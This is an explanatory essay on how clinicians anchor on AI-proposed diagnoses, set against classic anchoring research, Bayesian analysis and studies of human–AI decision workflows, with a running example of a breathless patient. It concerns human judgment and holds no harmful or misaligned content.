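# Anchoring on AI diagnoses and the consider-the-opposite strategy

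## What does it mean to anchor on an AI's diagnosis?

Anchoring is the tendency for a number or answer seen first to pull later judgments toward it. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with numbers. People who have just considered a high figure tend to give higher estimates than people who have just considered a low one, even when the figure is irrelevant to the question. Anchoring is now also a concern with AI systems that read medical scans, because a doctor may see the AI's proposed diagnosis before forming her own opinion.

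A man comes to hospital short of breath, with a cough, a slight fever and a pain that sharpens when he breathes in. An AI system labels his chest scan "pneumonia", and the label is already on the screen when the doctor opens the image. Pneumonia fits his symptoms, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung that can be fatal and is treated with anti-clotting drugs rather than antibiotics. The doctor might have considered both conditions without the label, but after seeing it she may look for signs of infection, find some, and prescribe antibiotics when the man has a clot.

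### The wheel of fortune

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. They then asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and to estimate the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

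Using a wheel gives people no reason to treat the number as a hint, as a sensible person might if a teacher or a colleague had suggested 65. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack explain in *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, that researchers present anchors as random to discourage people from reading information into them. The result has held up well. In *Twin-2K-500*, a survey of 2,058 people in the United States, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked for the number of African countries in the United Nations after an anchor of either 12 or 65, and the mean answers were 26.36 and 48.22, respectively.

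Anchoring also affects professionals. Mussweiler and his co-authors describe a study of trial judges, with more than 15 years of experience on average, who read a rape case and then a sentencing demand of either 12 or 34 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, although they knew the demand came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor.

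To compare results like these, researchers need a common measure. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, asked one group for estimates without any anchor, and then took the anchors for other participants from the low and the high end of those answers (the 15th and 85th percentiles). From their work comes the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (typical estimate under the high anchor − typical estimate under the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

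Suppose the AI gives the breathless man a risk score for a clot instead of a label. Two groups of doctors see the same file, but one group sees a score of 10% and the other sees 60%. The first group's median estimate of his risk is 20% and the second's is 40%. The estimates differ by 20 points and the scores, which are the anchors, differ by 50, so the index is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. An index of 0 would mean that the scores made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean that the estimates differed by as much as the scores did. The same formula gives about 0.36 for the 1974 experiment.

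The index can be higher when the anchor looks relevant. *Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) used a mobile game whose players predict things like flight times and share prices. Players who opened an extra hint saw either a high or a low figure from recent records, and the mean index over all questions was 0.61. For some questions the researchers replaced the fact with an invented prediction from a member of the game's staff, and these predictions moved the players more than the facts did. This may be relevant to AI, because its output also reaches the doctor as a verdict on the question she has to answer. But a hint from the game, unlike a number from a wheel, may deserve some weight, and the index doesn't measure how much of the movement was a mistake.

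### From a number to a diagnosis

*The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) tested anchoring with the same kind of clot, but without AI. The researchers mailed a vignette, a written patient case, to family physicians in Iowa, and 191 replied. The patient was a 32-year-old woman with much the same complaints as the man above. Some physicians first had to say whether her chance of a pulmonary embolism was greater or less than 1%, while the others were asked the same question with 90%. All of them then gave their own estimates, which averaged 23% after the low anchor and 53% after the high one.

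The physicians also marked what they would do next, and here the two groups did not differ. This may be because a treatment plan is much coarser than a percentage. Brewer and colleagues graded the plans of 174 physicians in three steps (wait, test, and treat or admit), and for 112 of them the most aggressive step was a test. Two doctors who put the risk at 23% and 53% may both be right to order a lung scan. Brewer and colleagues favour a more complicated explanation, in which the anchor also changes how large a given percentage feels. Either way, a large shift in an estimate need not change what the doctor does, and findings about numbers may not carry over unchanged to diagnoses.

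A diagnosis is a category, with no halfway point between pneumonia and a clot, so the pull of an AI's label can't be measured as a distance on a scale. It can show in how the doctor searches for other explanations. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes anchoring on an AI's decision as a skewed perception that "limits the exploration of alternative hypotheses". With the breathless man, the doctor might list fewer possible causes, never ask the question that would have made her think of a clot, or not order the test that would reveal one. Anchoring can also show in her final answer, when she agrees with a wrong label.

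Agreement with a correct AI diagnosis is much weaker evidence of anchoring than agreement with a wrong one, since the clinician might well have reached the correct diagnosis alone. Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by how often people agreed with an AI's prediction, but only in cases where the person had some reason to answer differently. Their participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. The researchers picked eight moderately difficult cases that the AI had got right and showed participants the reverse of its prediction. Someone who had learned the task could catch these errors, so agreeing with them was some evidence of the AI's influence.

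The same paper includes a small mathematical model that defines "too much pull" precisely for categories. A rational doctor starts with how common each illness is, multiplies by how well the patient's signs fit each one, and multiplies again by how strongly the AI's output points to one or the other. An anchored doctor does the same but raises the AI's contribution to a power, β, greater than 1. Suppose that before a doctor sees the AI's label, everything she knows makes a clot three times as likely as pneumonia, and that the AI produces the label "pneumonia" twice as often for patients with pneumonia as for patients with a clot. If the AI says "pneumonia" and β = 1, the odds are 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 to 1 in favour of a clot, and she keeps looking for one. At β = 2, the same evidence gives odds of 3 ÷ 2², or 0.75 to 1, and she settles on pneumonia. Researchers can't measure a doctor's β directly,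 so in experiments they count how often people agree with the AI.

### Anchoring, automation bias and overreliance

Writers on AI in medicine use several terms, with different meanings, for what may have gone wrong in the case of the breathless man. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, whatever the psychological cause. Both terms describe behaviour, so an observer who knew the true diagnosis and had watched the doctor at work could apply them without knowing what she was thinking.

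To say that she anchored on the AI's diagnosis is to say that seeing the word "pneumonia" before she judged caused her judgment to end up nearer to it. Mussweiler and colleagues point out that "anchoring" describes only the direction of an influence, not its mechanism. Psychologists have several rival theories of that mechanism.

So watching one doctor accept one wrong label can't establish anchoring. She may have been at the end of a night shift and checked nothing, her department may discourage doctors from overruling the software, or she may have said pneumonia anyway. To find an anchoring effect, a researcher has to show the same scan to comparable doctors with a different label, or with none, and see whether their answers differ. Even then, an AI's label, unlike a number from the wheel of fortune, usually carries some information, so a doctor who moves towards it may be reasoning well.

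Rastogi and colleagues argue that misplaced reliance due to anchoring works differently from misplaced reliance due to trust, and so needs different countermeasures. If a doctor overrates the AI's accuracy, showing her its error record might be enough. That would probably do less for a doctor who knows the record but, once she has read "pneumonia", does not think of clots. Some earlier research, however, treated anchoring on an AI's output as part of automation bias.

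### Who answers first, and how to count

A hospital can show a doctor the AI's answer before she gives any answer herself (an AI-first workflow) or after she records a provisional answer, which she may then revise (a human-first workflow). *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compares the two workflows among veterinary radiologists, calling the first one-step and the second two-step.

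The human-first workflow records what the doctor thought before the AI could influence her. The table shows such a record for ten invented patients, each with either pneumonia or a clot. The breathless man is patient 5.

| Patient | Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Doctor's final answer | True cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| 2 | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia |
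| 3 | clot | clot | clot | clot |
| 4 | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| 5 | clot | pneumonia | pneumonia | clot |
| 6 | clot | pneumonia | clot | clot |
| 7 | pneumonia | clot | clot | clot |
| 8 | clot | pneumonia | clot | pneumonia |
| 9 | pneumonia | clot | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| 10 | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia | clot |

The agreement rate is the share of the doctor's final answers that match the AI's. Hers match for all but patients 6, 8 and 9, so the rate is 7 out of 10, or 70%. The switch rate is the share of cases in which she changed to the AI's answer, out of those where her first answer differed from it. They differed on patients 5 to 9, and she changed for patients 5 and 7, so the rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

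Neither rate measures error. Switching made the doctor wrong about patient 5 and right about patient 7, while holding firm left her right about patients 6 and 9 but wrong about patient 8. Measuring overreliance requires the last column. The AI was wrong about patients 5, 6, 9 and 10, and the doctor's final answer matched its mistake for patients 5 and 10. But she had diagnosed patient 10 with pneumonia before she saw any label, so the AI cannot have misled her there. In an AI-first workflow, she would not have recorded a first answer, so patients 5 and 10 would look the same and nobody could calculate a switch rate.

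The two rates can differ widely in practice. Fogliato and colleagues studied radiologists who examined X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each, with an AI that marked every finding as present or absent. In the human-first group, final diagnoses matched the AI's on 89% of findings. That figure doesn't by itself show deference, because the AI marked only 11% of findings as present, and much of the agreement was that a finding was absent. After seeing the AI's answers, these radiologists changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. Of those changes, 65 were towards the AI's answer, which is roughly 5% of the findings on which they had at first disagreed with it.

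The radiologists may have switched so rarely because they had good grounds for their first answers, or because they had anchored on those answers. Psychologists have found that people's own starting values can act as anchors, just as supplied ones do. A human-first workflow might therefore replace some anchoring on the AI's answer with anchoring on the doctor's own first guess.

The breathless man's case raises three questions. Does seeing the label "pneumonia" make his doctor more likely to diagnose pneumonia than if she had seen the scan alone? Would recording her own answer first have made a difference? Would it help if she had to give reasons why the label might be wrong, a method psychologists call consider-the-opposite? Researchers have used AI diagnoses to test whether the order of answers matters. They have tested consider-the-opposite mostly with anchors that did not come from an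 AI, so how well those results apply to a label on a scan is partly a matter of judgment.

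## Why does an answer seen first pull later judgment?

A doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis of pneumonia and then makes the same diagnosis may have stopped looking once that answer seemed good enough. The AI's diagnosis may instead have made her think of signs of infection, or she may have assumed that it was well founded. Psychologists have a theory of anchoring for each of these possibilities. In another theory, called scale distortion, the anchor changes the number a person uses to express an opinion but not the opinion itself.

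As an example of scale distortion, suppose a manager has to rate an analyst's work over the past year from 0 to 100. On her own, she would choose 60, but an AI system that has read the analyst's reports proposes 80, and she settles on 70.

### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman explained the wheel-of-fortune result by proposing that people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Jacowitz and Kahneman later added that people who don't know the exact answer have a range of answers they would accept, and stop at the edge nearest the anchor. If the manager would accept anything from 50 to 70, she stops at 70 when the AI proposes 80, but would have stopped at 50 if it had proposed 30.

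The best evidence for adjustment involves anchors that people supply themselves. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may think of 0°C, know that this is too high, and work downwards. In Epley and Gilovich's *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants described how they had reached their answers, and they mentioned adjusting only when they had started from a number of their own. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), by the same researchers, showed that such adjustments tend to fall short of the correct answer, and that an uncertain anchor from an outside source doesn't set off adjustment at all. An AI's score is an outside anchor of this kind.

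Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) disagreed on this last point. They concluded that people do adjust from anchors they are given, but that the adjustment is hard to detect because people are often unsure whether to go up or down. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds a reason why people stop adjusting early. Uncertain people avoid extreme answers, and an anchor makes answers far from it feel more extreme. With 80 on the screen, the manager may feel that a rating of 55 is drastic.

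The theory is harder to apply to a diagnosis, because there are no halfway points between one illness and another for the doctor to move through. The nearest equivalent is a doctor who checks the label against the patient and considers another illness only if the label doesn't fit. Pneumonia fits the breathless man, so she stops at once, and she would have stopped just as quickly if the label had been "clot".

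### Selective accessibility

In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler proposed that an anchor works through the knowledge it brings to mind. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines a river of about that length and looks for facts that fit, such as how far the United States stretches from north to south. If the question had mentioned 200 miles, she might have thought about the size of Louisiana instead. Those facts are still fresh when she gives her own estimate, so they count for more than they should.

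Their first experiment tested whether the number alone could pull estimates. They asked students whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin was taller or shorter than a given height, either 150 or 25 metres. Some students then estimated its height and others its width. A parallel version used Cologne Cathedral. A number alone should pull estimates of width about as much as estimates of height, whereas facts about height are of little use for judging width. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions concerned the same dimension, and by 0.24 when the dimension changed. Each group had only eight people, so these figures are very rough.

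A later experiment in the same paper measured response times. Students took longer to make the comparison when the anchor was plausible than when it was absurd, but then gave their own estimates faster, as one would expect if they had already recalled relevant information. Absurd anchors still moved estimates at least as much as plausible ones. For example, students had to say whether the river Elbe was longer or shorter than 45,000 km, which a person can do without recalling anything about the Elbe. Strack and Mussweiler supposed that people adjust from an absurd anchor to the nearest believable length and may then test whether the river is that long, so even their account includes some adjustment.

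Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, regard the theory as already falsified. They cite a 2019 study by Harris and colleagues, which failed to replicate one of the theory's key results, and a 2021 paper by Bahník, which found that anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value.

Selective accessibility is nevertheless the theory that applies most naturally to a diagnosis. Having read "pneumonia", the doctor notices the fever and the cough but never asks whether one of the man's legs has been swollen, which would have pointed to a clot. Similarly, the manager who sees a score of 80 may remember a report that clients praised and not two missed deadlines. A diagnosis is also already a hypothesis, whereas someone has to turn a number like 150 metres into one. So doctors may think this way even if anchoring on numbers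 has another cause, though experiments with rivers and monuments can't show that they do.

### Scale distortion

Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes how people use a scale. *Semantic cross-scale numerical anchoring* diagrams their example, the weight of a giraffe. With no anchor, 1,000 pounds may seem a reasonable estimate. To someone who has just considered a weight of 15 pounds, it may seem far too large, so she gives a lower figure even though her mental picture of the giraffe hasn't changed.

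In Frederick and Mochon's experiments, seeing a number changed people's answers on the same scale but not their related judgments on similar scales. If the number had made people imagine a smaller giraffe, for example, their related judgments about the giraffe should have changed too.

*Anchoring without scale distortion* reports a result that is hard to explain with the theory. After people saw the anchor, the researchers asked them twelve other questions about values on the same scale before asking for the estimate. Under the theory, those values should have reset people's sense of the scale, but the estimates still followed the original anchor, and the number people had considered just before estimating had no substantial effect.

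If the theory is right, the manager's opinion of the analyst has not changed, but a 60 looks harsh next to an 80, so she expresses the same opinion as a 70. The theory would also fit Brewer and colleagues' finding that an anchor shifted physicians' risk estimates but not their treatment plans.

Scale distortion can hardly explain a wrong diagnosis, because "pneumonia" and "clot" are not points on a scale that an anchor could distort. It could still do harm where a number triggers a decision. If the firm pays a bonus to everyone rated 70 or above, the analyst gets one even though nobody's opinion of her has changed. A hospital that orders a lung scan whenever the estimated risk is above a fixed threshold would have the same problem.

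### The anchor as a hint

People usually assume that a question contains nothing irrelevant, so they may take a number in it as a clue to the answer. This explanation grew out of the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation and has no single founding experiment. Its critics have mostly tested it with anchors that nobody could mistake for a clue. Strack and Mussweiler, for instance, told their students that the values were random, and argued that nobody would take 45,000 km as a suggestion for the length of the Elbe. In *Comparing Is Believing* (1999), Mussweiler and Strack again judged that this kind of inference was not enough to explain anchoring.

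That is a good argument against hints as the whole explanation of anchoring, but it is much weaker when the anchor comes from an AI, because an AI's output usually does carry information. The doctor may move towards "pneumonia" because she thinks the system is often right, and the manager may move towards 80 because the AI has read every report and she has read a few. The theory applies equally well to diagnoses and ratings. Whether people give the AI more weight than it deserves is a separate question.

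### What each theory predicts

The theories differ on what would weaken the influence of the AI's answer. None of the experiments above varied whether people saw the anchor before or after the evidence, so the predictions about order in this table are inferences from the theories.

| Theory | Showing the AI's answer after the evidence instead of before it | More time to judge | Reasons against the AI's answer |
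|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Less pull, if the person already has a starting point | Less pull | Less pull, if the reasons make her adjust further |
| Selective accessibility | Less pull, but some remains | Little change | Less pull |
| Scale distortion | No change, if she still sees it before choosing a number | Little change | Little change |
| Anchor as a hint | No change | No change, unless she learns something new | Less pull, if the reasons cast doubt on the AI |

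The explanations differ first on whether order matters. A doctor who has examined the man and leans towards a clot already has a starting point, so a label that arrives later can't become one. Under selective accessibility, the later label can still prompt her to look again for signs of infection, but by then she has also thought about clots. Under scale distortion, all that matters is whether the manager has seen the 80 by the time she picks her own number. A doctor who treated the label purely as evidence should reach the same diagnosis in either order, because a hint is equally informative whenever it arrives. If order does affect the diagnosis, hints can't fully explain the label's pull.

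Asking for reasons against the AI's answer follows most directly from selective accessibility, because those reasons are the evidence that the anchor kept out of mind. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, based their consider-the-opposite strategy on that theory and found that the strategy reduced anchoring. A manager who has adjusted too little has already rejected 80, so she would gain more from reasons why 70, where she stopped, is still too high. If she has only misused the scale, neither set of reasons would help much, because her opinion of the analyst was never wrong.

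### Does more time help?

Adjustment takes time, so insufficient adjustment is the only one of the four theories that clearly predicts less anchoring when people have longer to think. Selective accessibility gives no such assurance, since a doctor who thinks about pneumonia for longer may only recall more signs of pneumonia. Röseler and colleagues turned the prediction about time into a formula:

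adjustment = number of steps taken so far × size of each step

A person adjusts away from the anchor in steps until satisfied with the answer, and each step takes time. If the manager moves down 5 points every three seconds and is satisfied after two steps, she goes from 80 to 70. If she has to answer after four seconds, she has taken only one step and says 75. People in a hurry should therefore end up nearer to the anchor.

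Röseler and colleagues tested this with 898 participants across four preregistered studies, meaning that they published their plans before collecting the data.

In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below an anchor, a number set at half or twice the real length. One group had two minutes for 30 rivers, though only the first six counted, and the other had no time limit. The anchors had a very large effect. Estimates after high anchors exceeded those after low ones by an average of 1,629 km in the hurried group and 1,507 km in the unhurried group, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

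In another of the studies, 368 participants answered three of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, such as the top speed of a house cat. The anchor was presented as another participant's answer. People with a 7-second limit answered in about 4 seconds on average, compared with 10 for the rest. The anchoring effect was again large, and again it was no larger under time pressure.

In the two remaining studies, the researchers changed how people answered so that they could respond faster, and the usual anchoring effect disappeared. When 290 people marked the distances between cities on a line, their estimates erred in the direction away from the anchor. When 60 people chose between two possible counts of a letter on a screen, the anchor had no reliable effect. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02 (95% confidence interval about −0.05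 to 0.09).

Röseler and colleagues conclude that psychologists should discard the idea of steady adjustment in one direction, but they still favour some theory of adjustment, perhaps one in which people move back and forth before they settle. The evidence against one-way adjustment comes mainly from the studies of rivers and of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, because the other two showed no ordinary anchoring effect for time pressure to strengthen. The experimenters also supplied all the anchors, so the studies don't test anchors that people generate themselves, as in the vodka question, where Epley and Gilovich had their best evidence.

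An AI's output is also an anchor from outside, so the result bears on the doctor and the manager. It suggests that looking at the same label for a few more seconds, or even a couple of minutes, would not by itself reduce the anchor's pull much. It has little bearing on a doctor who spends an extra half hour on the patient and orders another test, since she would be gathering new evidence as well as thinking for longer.

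### How robust is anchoring?

The disputes about mechanism have not cast much doubt on the effect itself. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average size at 0.825 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two group means divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 is large. The effect remained large after the researchers corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive findings. In 2014, Klein and colleagues repeated some classic anchoring questions in 36 samples and found stronger effects than in the original study.

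About 94% of the variation among the results in the meta-analysis reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average effect is a poor guide to any particular experiment. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or belonged to a different dimension from the question. The result for random numbers suggests that ordinary anchoring comes partly from people taking the anchor as a hint. Anchoring was also weaker when people had a financial incentive or researchers tried to debias them, although paying for accuracy made no difference in the 1974 experiment.

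The evidence for anchoring is weaker for prices than for factual questions. In *Anchoring in economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) combined 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for something, and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, drew on more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that the available measures can't reliably identify who is prone to anchoring. A hospital therefore can't rely on these measures to find susceptible doctors and protect only them.

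The anchoring claim with the weakest support is that a number can act as an anchor merely by being in view. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on a blog about replication, distinguishes this effect from ordinary anchoring, in which the number at least concerns the question, and finds that the incidental effect does not hold up. Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments. Numbers that flash by too quickly for people to notice don't seem to work either, since Röseler and others failed to replicate an early report that they did. The patient number in the corner of the breathless man's scan is therefore unlikely to affect his doctor's estimate of his risk. An AI's risk score is much more like the anchors that do work, because the doctor reads it and it answers the question she is trying to answer.

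## When is following the AI a bias, and when is it good sense?

An AI's diagnosis, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, usually carries information, so a doctor who ignored it would often do worse. Whether her shift towards the AI's diagnosis is a bias depends on how far she should have shifted. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives an answer if the AI's reliability is known.

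### How far should the doctor move?

Suppose the breathless man has either pneumonia or a clot, and his doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 30% before seeing any label. The AI has a sensitivity of 90%, so it gives the label "pneumonia" to 90% of patients who have pneumonia. Its specificity is 80%, so it doesn't give that label to 80% of patients who don't have pneumonia. It labels his scan "pneumonia".

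Now imagine 100 patients like him. Thirty have pneumonia, and the AI labels 27 of them correctly. The other 70 have a clot, and the AI wrongly labels 14 of them "pneumonia". That makes 41 patients with the label, of whom 27 have the illness, so the doctor's answer should be 27 ÷ 41, or about 66%. The same calculation is often easier in odds:

odds after the label = odds before the label × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

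The odds start at 30 to 70, or 0.43 to 1. The label multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, giving 1.93 to 1, which is again a probability of 66%.

So the label should more than double her estimate and reverse her diagnosis. The evidence would justify that change, though someone who saw only that she changed her mind after reading "pneumonia" might suspect anchoring. If she moved only to 40%, she would be giving the AI too little weight.

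The man's pulse is also fast. Suppose a fast pulse is as common with a clot as with pneumonia, so it should not change the odds. But because the doctor has read "pneumonia", she takes the pulse as a sign of infection and doubles her odds from 1.93 to 3.86, a probability of about 79%. She would not have read the pulse that way without the label, so she has counted the AI's evidence twice, once as the AI's opinion and once as her own finding. In total, the label has multiplied her odds by 9 instead of 4.5. In the model that Rastogi and colleagues use, her β is about 1.5 instead of 1.

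The difference between 66% and 79% can change the man's care, even though pneumonia is the more likely diagnosis either way. The chance of a clot has dropped from 34% to 21%, so if she orders a lung scan only when that chance is at least 25%, he doesn't get one.

Psychologists call this kind of misreading predecisional information distortion. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, define it as evaluating new information with a bias towards the option already favoured. The theory of selective accessibility suggests that something similar might happen after an AI gives its label, but there is little direct evidence that it does.

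The closest test is *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022), which gave 248 family physicians in England two written cases each. After making an initial diagnosis, the physicians could ask for up to seven more facts, such as a normal heart tracing, that the researchers had chosen to have almost no diagnostic value. The physicians rated from 0 to 10 how strongly each fact supported the diagnosis. In the second case only, they saw a list of 12 possible diagnoses from a decision aid before asking for these facts.

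Physicians rated the nearly worthless facts as slightly more supportive of their own diagnosis with the list (5.82 on average) than without it (5.46), although the researchers had expected the list to make them more cautious. Kourtidis and colleagues suspect that physicians felt reassured when they found their own diagnosis on the list. The result only weakly supports double counting, because the case with the list always came second, and practice or tiredness might explain so small a difference. The physicians had also committed to a diagnosis before seeing the list, unlike a doctor who sees the AI's label first.

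### Evidence the doctor already has

The 66% figure assumes that errors in the AI's label are unrelated to what the doctor has seen. This is often untrue, since she and the AI may both have looked at the same scan.

Suppose her 30% already took into account a shadow she had seen on the lung. Among patients with such a shadow, the AI might label 95% of those with pneumonia and 60% of those with a clot as having pneumonia. The label would then multiply the odds of pneumonia by only 1.6, so her estimate should rise to about 40%. If she went to 66%, she would be counting the shadow twice, even though the label had not changed how she read anything else.

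Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model its consequences mathematically and show that they depend mainly on how much of the AI's information the person already has. If the overlap is small, even someone who makes the mistake does better with the AI than without it. If it is moderate, a weak AI makes her decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. If it is large, showing her the AI's answer is never the best arrangement, and either she or the AI should decide alone.

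Amin and colleagues contrast this with a perfectly rational person, whose decisions never get worse on average with extra information. So if people who know how reliable an AI is do worse with it than without it, they are misusing it in some way. Researchers can't tell from this test whether the cause is anchoring or correlation neglect.

### Two experiments with an overrated AI

Rastogi and colleagues ran two online experiments with their pass-or-fail task. Participants first practised on 15 students, and after each guess they saw the correct result and the AI's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate and picked practice cases that were consistent with that figure. Its actual accuracy on new students was about 66% in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

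In the first experiment, 47 participants judged 36 more students while seeing the AI's prediction for each. The time limit was 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and changed after every nine students. Each set of nine included two reversed predictions. Participants rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected about a tenth of the other predictions at every time limit.

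Rastogi and colleagues conclude that more time helps people adjust away from an AI's answer. The evidence is thin, since the estimated effect of time is only just distinguishable from zero. The conclusion also seems to conflict with the finding by Röseler and colleagues that time pressure makes no difference to anchoring on numbers. One possible reason for the difference is that Rastogi's participants had ten facts to read about each student, such as absences and past failures, and a pilot study had suggested that 10 seconds was about the least anyone needed. With 25 seconds, participants could take in more of these facts, so they may have had better evidence as well as more time to think.

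The second experiment had 479 participants and was designed so that people knew something the AI didn't. The AI used seven facts about each student, while participants saw those and three more, including hours of study. One group judged 40 students without the AI, with 25 seconds for each. The other four groups saw the AI's predictions:

- One had the same time for every student, about 18 seconds.
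- Another had 10 or 25 seconds at random.
- A third had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high.
- The last had the same timing as the third, and also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high".

The AI made a large difference in particular cases, although average accuracy was between 61% and 62% in all five groups. When the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, people working without it were right 61.8% of the time. People in the third AI group, who had the same 25 seconds for these cases, were right only 37.5% of the time.

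Those who also saw the confidence label did somewhat better, at 43.8%. The label probably explains most of the improvement, because the extra time alone had made almost no difference compared with equal or random timing, where the groups scored about 36%. But no group saw the label without the special timing, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The table compares people who had no AI with the group whose time depended on the AI's confidence but who saw no label. The figures in the first two rows are approximate and calculated from percentages that Rastogi and colleagues published.

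| Students | Correct without the AI | Correct with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (24 of 40) | 70% | 81% |
| AI wrong (16 of 40) | 50% | 31% |
| All 40 | 61.9% | 61% |

Rastogi and colleagues attribute the loss in the second row to anchoring bias.

### Collins's objection

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, disagrees. The fault lay in what the researchers told the participants, who had heard that the AI was 85% accurate and had watched it perform at that level. Anyone who uses advice will do worse when it is wrong, and the only way to avoid this is to ignore the advice altogether. Collins also points out that following the AI helped people when it was right. In this experiment the gains and losses nearly cancelled out because the AI was about as accurate as the people.

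Bayes' rule makes the objection stronger. If an AI is 85% accurate for passes and fails alike, its prediction multiplies the odds of the predicted result by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or 5.7. A participant who believes this should overrule the AI only when the student's file alone makes her more than 85% sure of the opposite result. In the first experiment, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's predictions, choosing students for whom the AI had put the chance of the correct result at between 60% and 80%. If those probabilities were roughly right, none of the eight files justified being 85% sure. A perfect reasoner who trusted the researchers would therefore have accepted all eight false predictions. The participants rejected about half of them even with the shortest time limit, so they either gave the AI less weight than its stated accuracy deserved or doubted the 85%.

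The effect of the confidence label also fits Collins's reading. People who learned that the AI's confidence was low followed its wrong predictions less often, as sensible users of advice would.

The objection to the word "bias" succeeds, because neither experiment shows that participants followed the AI more than they should have, given what they had heard about it. Collins also rejects the word "anchoring", which is less convincing. People who saw the AI's prediction did anchor on it in the directional sense, since they agreed with it more than people who hadn't seen it. His argument also doesn't show that bias was absent. Some participants may have read "fail" and then taken an innocent detail in the file as a bad sign, as the doctor did with the fast pulse. The experiments can't detect this, because participants rated their confidence as low, medium or high, if at all, and never said how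 likely they thought each result was before and after seeing the prediction.

Collins also makes the broader claim that people usually anchor on AI too little. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. This suggests that people use AI badly, but not whether they rely on it too much or too little. Doctors can fall short of a better AI by overruling its correct answers, or fall short of what they would have done alone by accepting its wrong ones.

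### A theorem about complete anchoring

In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) prove that a team in which the person anchors completely on the AI is always less accurate than the algorithm alone.

In their model, an algorithm ranks all the possible answers, one of which is correct, and shows a person the top few. The person also has a ranking and picks whichever answer on the shortlist stands highest in it. Both rankings contain random errors. They follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of answers it puts in the wrong order:

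probability of a ranking is proportional to e^(−φ × number of pairs in the wrong order)

A larger φ means a more accurate ranker. If the person is not anchored, her ranking varies around the true order, independently of the algorithm's. If she is completely anchored, she treats the algorithm's ranking as the true order, and her own ranking varies around it. The theorem holds however accurate the person and the algorithm are, and for any shortlist that leaves her a choice.

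If an AI gives a doctor a shortlist of two diagnoses, the first might be correct in 60% of similar cases, the second in 25%, and neither in the remaining 15%. A completely anchored doctor picks the first diagnosis 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, but which one she picks has nothing to do with the patient. She is right in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 25% = 53% of cases, while always picking the first would make her right in 60%. Picking the second in this way can't improve her accuracy, because it is less likely to be correct than the first.

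Now suppose she has examined the patient and knows something the AI doesn't. She picks the first entry 90% of the time when it is correct, and the second 60% of the time when it is correct. She is then right in 0.9 × 60% + 0.6 × 25% = 69% of cases, compared with the AI's 60%. Donahue and colleagues prove that this kind of gain is guaranteed in their model when the person and the algorithm are equally accurate, their rankings are independent, and the shortlist has two entries. In their simulations of partial anchoring with five possible answers, the pair could still do better than either alone if the anchoring was weak or the shortlist was short.

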